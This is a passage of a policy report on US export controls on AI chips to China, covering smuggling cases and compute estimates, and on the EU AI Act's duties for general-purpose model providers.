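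TPP does not measure memory, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model generates text. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it was a good chip for running models, though a poor one for training them. BIS had written the 2023 rule with training in mind. Export Compliance Daily quotes the agency as wanting to catch chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

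### Memory chips and model weights

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. A Chinese firm that designs its own processor still needs this memory, and only a few companies make it well. The rule requires a licence to export stacks that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which covered every type then in production. It does not cover memory packaged with a processor, so it did not stop sales of the H20. This control remains in force.

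Six weeks later BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied far beyond China. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few limits, countries under arms embargoes remained almost entirely shut out, and most other countries faced caps on their purchases. The basic national cap was a total TPP of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met security requirements could get permission to build larger data centres.

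The rule also put trained models under export control for the first time, through a new list entry numbered 4E091. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110, but exempted published weights. If a customer rented American computers from a cloud company, trained a covered model and sent it abroad without a licence, the cloud company could be liable for aiding the violation. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud companies to ask customers whether they planned to export the model.

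Nobody ever had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, but its text stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. This caused confusion because it had rewritten older provisions that the administration wanted to keep. On 31 May 2026, BIS had to issue guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences under the 2023 rule, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026.

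Dropping the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights seems odd given Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Under the rule, developers would at least have known the threshold in advance.

### The H20 blocked, then sold

The Trump administration began by tightening the controls on China. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any other chip with similar memory or data-transfer speeds, needed a licence for export to China. This closed the gap left by the TPP formula. Nvidia disclosed the letter six days later and took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and supply contracts it could no longer use.

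The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip's sales in China. The licence requirement remained, but BIS was now approving licences, so this report classes the control as weakened rather than revoked.

This arrangement fits poorly with the control's national security purpose, because a 15% payment in August did nothing to reduce any danger the H20 posed in April. If the chip posed no danger, the April letter cost an American company billions of dollars for no reason. Officials argued that selling an inferior chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which may be right, but the same argument would have applied in April.

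### The conditions for H200 sales

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the threshold for the strictest category.

The January 2026 rule, which carried this out, allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's published speed, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over the limit, with a TPP of about 36,000 for the B200.

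To get the more lenient review, an exporter must certify that the chip is already on sale in the United States and that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. The combined TPP of units sent to China cannot exceed half that of units shipped to American customers since the product's launch. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, exporters could send China up to 500,000. The cap applies to each product separately and rises with American sales, and there is no overall cap.

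An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves, to check that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. Routing the chips through the United States also let the government tax them. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government could tax chips arriving from Taiwan on their way to China as imports, and Trump imposed a 25% tariff on them the day before the rule took effect.

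Other conditions cover what happens after delivery. The buyer can't be a military user and must screen anyone who rents the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places. A buyer that runs a cloud service must agree not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS consents. These sales therefore carry a limited control on model weights, although the general control never took effect.

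These last conditions are the hardest to enforce. The laboratory can measure a chip before it is exported, but once the chip is in a Chinese data centre, BIS depends largely on what the customer tells the exporter. The rule lets BIS check the certifications by any method it chooses, but does not give it a right to inspect the site.

Under the rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in China gets case-by-case review, but if it wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will refuse the licence. Case-by-case review also applies only to exports from the United States, so a dealer who already holds the chips abroad can't use it. That limit makes sense because it forces sales through the American laboratory. The stricter treatment of the Malaysian data centre is harder to justify on security grounds, since American officials can inspect chips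 more easily in Malaysia than in China.

### The affiliates rule and the minerals deal

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that can buy a wide range of American goods only under licence, whatever the goods' performance. A listed company could often avoid this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions, with immediate effect, to any business at least 50% owned by listed parties (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”*, 2025).

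This affiliates rule was in effect for six weeks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. In exchange, China suspended its new worldwide controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* adds that China agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

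The rule would have returned automatically on 10 November 2026 without further action, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. China announced on the same day that it would keep its own controls on 16 American organisations suspended for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

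The affiliates rule is closest to "enacted but not yet in force", since its text is complete and it is due to return in January. That date may move again, though, because the two governments are exchanging short extensions and are clearly still negotiating.

The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for AI chips than for products below the performance thresholds and the supplies that chip factories need. Any company with a Chinese parent already needs a licence for chips on the performance list, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List.

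### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could legally rent one over the internet. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips and lease access to them to a laboratory in Beijing, so long as the chips stayed in Malaysia.

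The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply listed chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries.

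Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 758 H100s at 15,824 each. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The TPP threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model in a single rented data centre, but it still allows smaller projects.

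Linked data centres count as one if they share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing across several sites. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips arrive needs a licence at that point. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, which matters to companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

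Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is vague but serious for a business that must keep buying new chips. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so operators may have to worry about past business as well.

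The same rule also requires a licence to send any listed chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports, so Microsoft can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. To stop Chinese firms from having their own designs made abroad, BIS also made it harder for chip factories to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not restricted.

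BIS will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case. A Chinese company that wants to own chips in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, so the rule is more lenient on renting chips than on buying them. Its effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants. The rule is in force but untested, and was barely two weeks old by early December.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Agencies don't usually announce that others wrote their regulations. The statement gives no reason, but the White House may have stopped trusting the normal process on a subject so closely tied to its dealings with China.

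### Which controls survived

The core of the October 2023 rule has survived a change of president and a trade war. The 4,800 threshold and the licence requirement for Chinese companies, wherever they operate, still apply. The control on memory chips also remains, although Chinese officials reportedly asked for relief from it during the 2025 trade talks. These rules count as in force and used because BIS has refused and granted licences under them and prosecutors have brought smuggling cases.

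The administration gave up three other restrictions for different reasons. It chose to drop the Diffusion Rule after protests from chip companies and from allies who resented the caps, and China gave nothing in return. It suspended the affiliates rule in an open exchange for minerals. It stopped refusing licences for the H20 and then the H200 in return for money, and in the hope of keeping Chinese customers on American technology.

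The H200 decision is the most serious retreat. The United States now permits sales of a chip that it would almost certainly have refused to license a year earlier, and BIS made the change in a single day. In 2023 BIS judged that chips with a sixth of the H200's TPP could help train AI for military use. It did not withdraw that judgement in the January 2026 rule, and justified the change by citing the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The conditions on H200 sales and the presumption of denial for Blackwell chips still limit exports.

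BIS can also tighten controls quickly. It took about a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 to China, and it needed only a letter to block the H20. If a statute had fixed the 2022 thresholds, Congress might have still been debating the A800 long after Nvidia had moved on to another design. The case for a statute is therefore stronger for a simple prohibition, from which officials might otherwise sell exemptions, than for technical limits that need frequent updating.

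### Chip bills in the defence budget

Congress spent 2026 trying to write such a prohibition into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The bill is an attractive place for it because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the act as one of three export-control measures that lawmakers were adding to the bill. The other two were the Chip Security Act, which as introduced would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, and the MATCH Act, which aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

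*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate's version had cleared committee. The two chambers then had to agree on one text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and congressional leaders expected to release the combined bill within days.

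The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As Faisal describes it, the ban would leave the H200 under case-by-case review. It would therefore keep the present limit in place without reversing the January rule. But during those 18 months, no president could allow Blackwell sales by announcement, as Trump did with the H200.

None of this was law in early December, and it might still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act was in 2025. That act would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. The Senate included it in its defence bill, but negotiators removed it in the final weeks. The January 2026 rule then made a similar priority for American customers a condition for selling the H200 to China.

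## Did the chip controls limit anyone, and do they count as AI safety policy?

Refusing a licence limits a Chinese developer only if the developer can't get the chips, or a good enough substitute, some other way. Researchers therefore try to estimate how much computing power China has and where it came from. They usually count in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations divided by that of an Nvidia H100. An H20 counts as about 0.15. Like TPP, the unit ignores memory, so it understates the H20's usefulness.

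### China's share of computing power

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It also found that the Chinese share had fallen over time and that Google alone owned about 25%. The 5% excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, includes both.

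| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of a world stock of roughly 20 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from the computing that Chinese models need, was almost the same. In October 2026 a study of customs records, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

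A small share could also reflect American companies' enormous spending on data centres. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, provides better evidence that the controls worked, because their effect on it is identifiable. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's expected 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. American controls on chipmaking machines also keep Huawei's manufacturer from matching the best Taiwanese factories.

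### Shortages at Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers rarely discuss chip shortages on the record, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

More recent evidence comes from unnamed sources. Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The November 2026 rule on rented chips doesn't cut off all access, since it allows licences and exempts small data centres. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot had also been looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe shortly before the rule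 took effect.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' measures against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The source added that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap with competitors could reach nine months, but chip controls would be only one cause.

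### How many chips did smugglers move?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the computing power inside China.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or been diverted in 2024 and 2025. These came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from two cases. It lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000.

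The other method started from the black market in China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the alleged chips reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000 smuggled chips, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million.

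Other estimates are broadly similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, published a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. But ChinaTalk built its smuggling figure on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed from the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 also rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single prosecution.

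Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs records can also differ for innocent reasons.

### The main prosecutions

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts eleven people charged in four federal cases since November 2025.

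| Case | What prosecutors allege | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a pass-through company in Southeast Asia, with at least $510 million of them sent on to China | One defendant pleaded guilty, one pleaded not guilty and one is at large |
| Earthmade Computer | $300 million of servers sent through Malaysia | Owner arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| Hao Global | $160 million of H100 and H200 chips exported, or nearly exported, from Texas | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors charged two others |
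| Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips exported by a sham property company in Florida; agents stopped 50 H200s | Charges filed in November 2025 |

Dennis adds these up to about $974 million, which is not the value of the chips that reached China. The Hao Global figure includes failed attempts, and prosecutors think only about $50 million of its chips arrived, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The total may be too low for Super Micro, because it counts only $510 million of the servers and prosecutors believe most of the $2.5 billion worth went to China.

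The smugglers relied mainly on false paperwork. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes workers in American warehouses replacing Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The shipping documents then listed the chips as ordinary computer parts.

The Super Micro case is more troubling because it involved a government inspection. Super Micro is not a defendant, but the indictment accuses Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor for the American server maker, of helping to set up dummy servers in December 2025 to replace machines that were already in China. A recording from the day before the inspection shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say Sun then lied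 to the Commerce Department's inspector. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

These cases show that the government enforces the controls, but slowly. The court will not sentence Sun until September 2027, more than two years after the shipments that the indictment values at $510 million, and the buyers in China will have had the servers all that time.

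### Stockpiles and rented chips

Chinese companies also bought many foreign chips legally before new rules restricted those chips. In the year before the October 2023 rule, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. They then bought roughly 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 ban, by ChinaTalk's count.

Huawei did the same with components. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung memory left over from the end of 2024, together with memory smuggled in 2025, could be enough for about 430,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026, more than a quarter of the total. Much of the silicon in its earlier chips also came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely only on Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The December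 2024 control may therefore have its full effect only in 2027, so it was too early to call it a failure based on Huawei's production in 2025.

Renting was the biggest gap in the chip controls. ChinaTalk estimates that it is Chinese developers' largest source of chips, and it was generally legal until 19 November 2026. ChinaTalk thinks the data centres are probably too far away for Chinese developers to use rented chips for large training runs. That seems doubtful because Moonshot reportedly feared that losing its rented chips would slow its releases, and it would have less reason to expect this if it used them only to answer customers' questions.

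Some Chinese-owned firms in the United States have also bought advanced chips and then leased or sold some to companies in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia loses money from the controls, but independent analysts also see a Chinese push towards self-sufficiency. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese products will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market this year. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting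 to train them. Chinese developers also advertise their models' efficiency. Z.AI, for example, says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times as large.

The other side points out that Chinese developers still want American hardware. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, reports that only two of the models it counts as developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that the preference for Western chips will last for years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

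These claims are more compatible than they sound. Chinese chips can take 90% of the Chinese market while remaining scarce if the US and Chinese governments together keep most Nvidia chips out. The controls can also have slowed Chinese developers so far while helping Huawei in the long run. The main disagreement is about whether China would have had more computing power, and better models, without the controls.

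Prices are probably the best available evidence that the chip controls limited Chinese buyers. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers wouldn't pay that if they could easily get enough good chips elsewhere, so the controls have clearly made computing more expensive. To show that the controls also sped up China's chip production, one would need evidence that it grew faster after 2022 than it would have under existing subsidies and plans alone. To show that they made Chinese developers more efficient, one would need evidence that those developers use less computing than American ones to reach the same performance at the same date, without training on American models' answers.

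The November 2026 rule offers another test. If Moonshot's next major release takes a year instead of six months, that would be good evidence that access to chips matters, though not conclusive. American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, which could also explain a delay. Comparing laboratories that relied mostly on rented chips with those that relied mostly on distillation would help separate the two effects.

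Licensed sales of the H200 make this harder to judge. The United States allowed them in January 2026, but Chinese customs officers were then ordered to block the chips, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from them, according to AI Central, a newsletter. In August TrendForce still considered shipments highly uncertain. If Chinese developers are short of chips in 2026, their own government is partly to blame. But its decision to block the chips may be a reaction to the American controls, which would support Huang's side.

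Nvidia had already made 250,000 H200s for China, according to IFP, a think tank that opposes the exports. Selling them would increase China's legally purchased computing power by more than half, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of all earlier purchases. IFP also argues that the factories could have used the same capacity to make better chips for American customers, so the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each H200 exported. If the sales go ahead, a Chinese advance in 2027 would be weak evidence about whether strict controls work.

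### Do chip controls count as safety policy?

The official purpose of the controls is military and economic advantage. When US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei announced the Hao Global case, he said that the country that controls these chips "will control AI technology". The controls don't require an American company to test a model, report an accident or delay a release, so a developer could train an extremely dangerous model on 100,000 Blackwell chips in Texas without breaking the rules.

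Supporters argue that the controls make safety easier by giving American developers a lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies extra time to build AI more carefully. Anthropic had earlier urged the government to protect America's advantage in computing power and crack down on smuggling. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the controls even if they did nothing for safety.

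The argument is sound but incomplete, because no rule requires anyone to use the lead for safety. Companies can use it to extend their advantage instead, especially when they are also racing one another. The US government's interventions in June 2026 kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days and delayed GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. Even a three-month lead over China would have allowed much longer checks, so the size of the lead doesn't seem to have limited caution.

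Another argument is that chips can be tracked. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that computing power is unusually easy to govern because training a leading model takes many physical chips that only a few companies can make. Governments can count chips and withhold them, which they can't do with an algorithm. Any future agreement to limit training would need a way to check where the chips are, and export licensing begins to provide one.

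So far, the chip controls have been a poor way to track where chips are and who uses them. When ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their computing served Chinese firms, none would answer. The Super Micro case suggests that stickers and site visits aren't enough to track the chips themselves. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would do this more directly if Congress passes it.

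Critics think the controls make the world less safe by deepening the rivalry between the US and China, the two countries that most need to agree. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued in January 2025 that a US-China AI arms race would have no winners and that treating AI as a contest undermines cooperation on shared dangers. If China's government believes the US wants to hold it back, it has less reason to trust US proposals for joint limits.

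The United States and China can still reach agreements despite the controls. In November 2024, two years after the controls began, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2025 truce over the affiliates rule also showed that China will make concessions in exchange for relief from export controls. The United States asked for rare earths and other minerals. It could also have asked for commitments on AI safety. It is impossible to know whether the two countries would have reached more agreements without the controls.

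If the controls do push Chinese developers towards more efficient training, they could also make AI safety laws less effective. Developers anywhere can copy a published technique, and dangerous models trained with less compute could more easily fall below the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 and the AI Act.

Chip controls are binding AI policy with a plausible but indirect benefit for safety. They belong in a separate category from laws that govern how developers handle dangerous models. Anyone who does count the October 2023 rule as a safety success should also count the decision to allow H200 sales as a safety failure.

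## What does the EU AI Act require of general-purpose model providers?

The AI Act regulates developers directly, unlike the chip controls, which let an American company train and release any model it likes. Its fifth chapter applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Every provider has four basic duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to those models.

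### Which models count as general-purpose

Under the Act, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That amount of compute is roughly what is needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset, and is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk.

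The criterion has exceptions in both directions. The rules don't cover a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, because it can do just one kind of task. An unusually versatile model can be covered even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

The rules cover a model once its provider makes it available in the EU, whether as a download, through an online service or inside an app. They can also cover a model kept in-house. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider that builds a model into its own systems is exempt only if the use is purely internal and not essential to any service for others, people's rights are unaffected, and the model does not present systemic risk. A developer could therefore have to meet all the duties for a frontier model that it never sells. It is less clear whether they apply if the developer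 uses that model only outside the EU.

### Duties for every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the four basic duties as the law stood in July 2026.

1. The provider must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. It covers the model's design, training, testing and energy use. The provider doesn't have to file it, but must hand it over if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, asks for it.
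2. It must give information to "downstream" companies that want to build the model into their own products. They need to know what the model can and can't do, and enough about it to meet their own duties under the Act.
3. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect notices from copyright owners who don't want their work used for data mining.
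4. It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it releases the model.

None of this requires a provider to make a model safer. The technical file is still useful for safety because it must include the results of the provider's own evaluations, which the AI Office could compare with the company's public statements.

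### When a model presents systemic risk

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since nobody can measure these before training, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. This power could cover a small model that learned much of its ability from a larger one.

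According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the two-week period can begin before the model exists. If the Commission discovers a model it wasn't notified about, it can designate the model on its own initiative.

With its notification, the provider can argue that the model is an exception and doesn't present systemic risk, but it has to prove this. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, it treats those duties as having applied since the model crossed the threshold, so waiting for the answer doesn't postpone them. A provider whose model the Commission designated can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

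The 10^25 FLOP threshold may soon cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, find other measures or create a quick way to contest the presumption.

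The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, and the Act requires it to do so when advances in technology make this necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. Raising it would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer companies, but a model that could help someone make a weapon would remain dangerous even after more capable models are released.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

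Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on against hackers.

The wording of *Article 55*, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, contains almost no numbers. It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, how long testing should take or how many days a company has to report an incident. This flexibility helps the law keep up with changing technology, but it also gives providers plenty of room to argue that they have done enough.

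### Open models and modified models

Providers of open models, which anyone can download, use, change and share, have fewer duties unless the model presents systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
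| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification and the Article 55 duties | No | No | Yes |

For a model to qualify as open, its provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use. The provider also can't make money from access. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or collects personal data from users that it doesn't strictly need for security.

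A company that modifies someone else's model usually doesn't become a provider. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, it becomes one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only the changes and any new training data. The test doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later versions count as the same model, according to a law firm's briefing, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

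The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a customer modifying it would become a provider at a third of that, or about 1.3 × 10^25. Few customers would use that much compute. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. If Llama's developer had kept its figure secret and a customer couldn't estimate it, the customer would therefore become a provider at about a quarter of the compute.

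The one-third compute test is a poor guide to danger. A company can train an open model to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute, so this training would almost certainly fall below the threshold. The EU rules deal with this mainly by requiring the original provider to consider, before publishing the weights, how others could remove its safeguards.

### Three August deadlines

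The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to any model released from that date. A provider that ignored them in the first year was breaking the law, but the Commission couldn't fine it or use its other enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments to the Act delayed other duties but did not change this date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama 3, from July 2024, is one of these models. The long transition probably matters less for safety than it seems, because developers often replace their leading models.

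### The Code of Practice

Article 55's vague terms left providers unsure what would satisfy the Commission. Thirteen independent experts therefore wrote a Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

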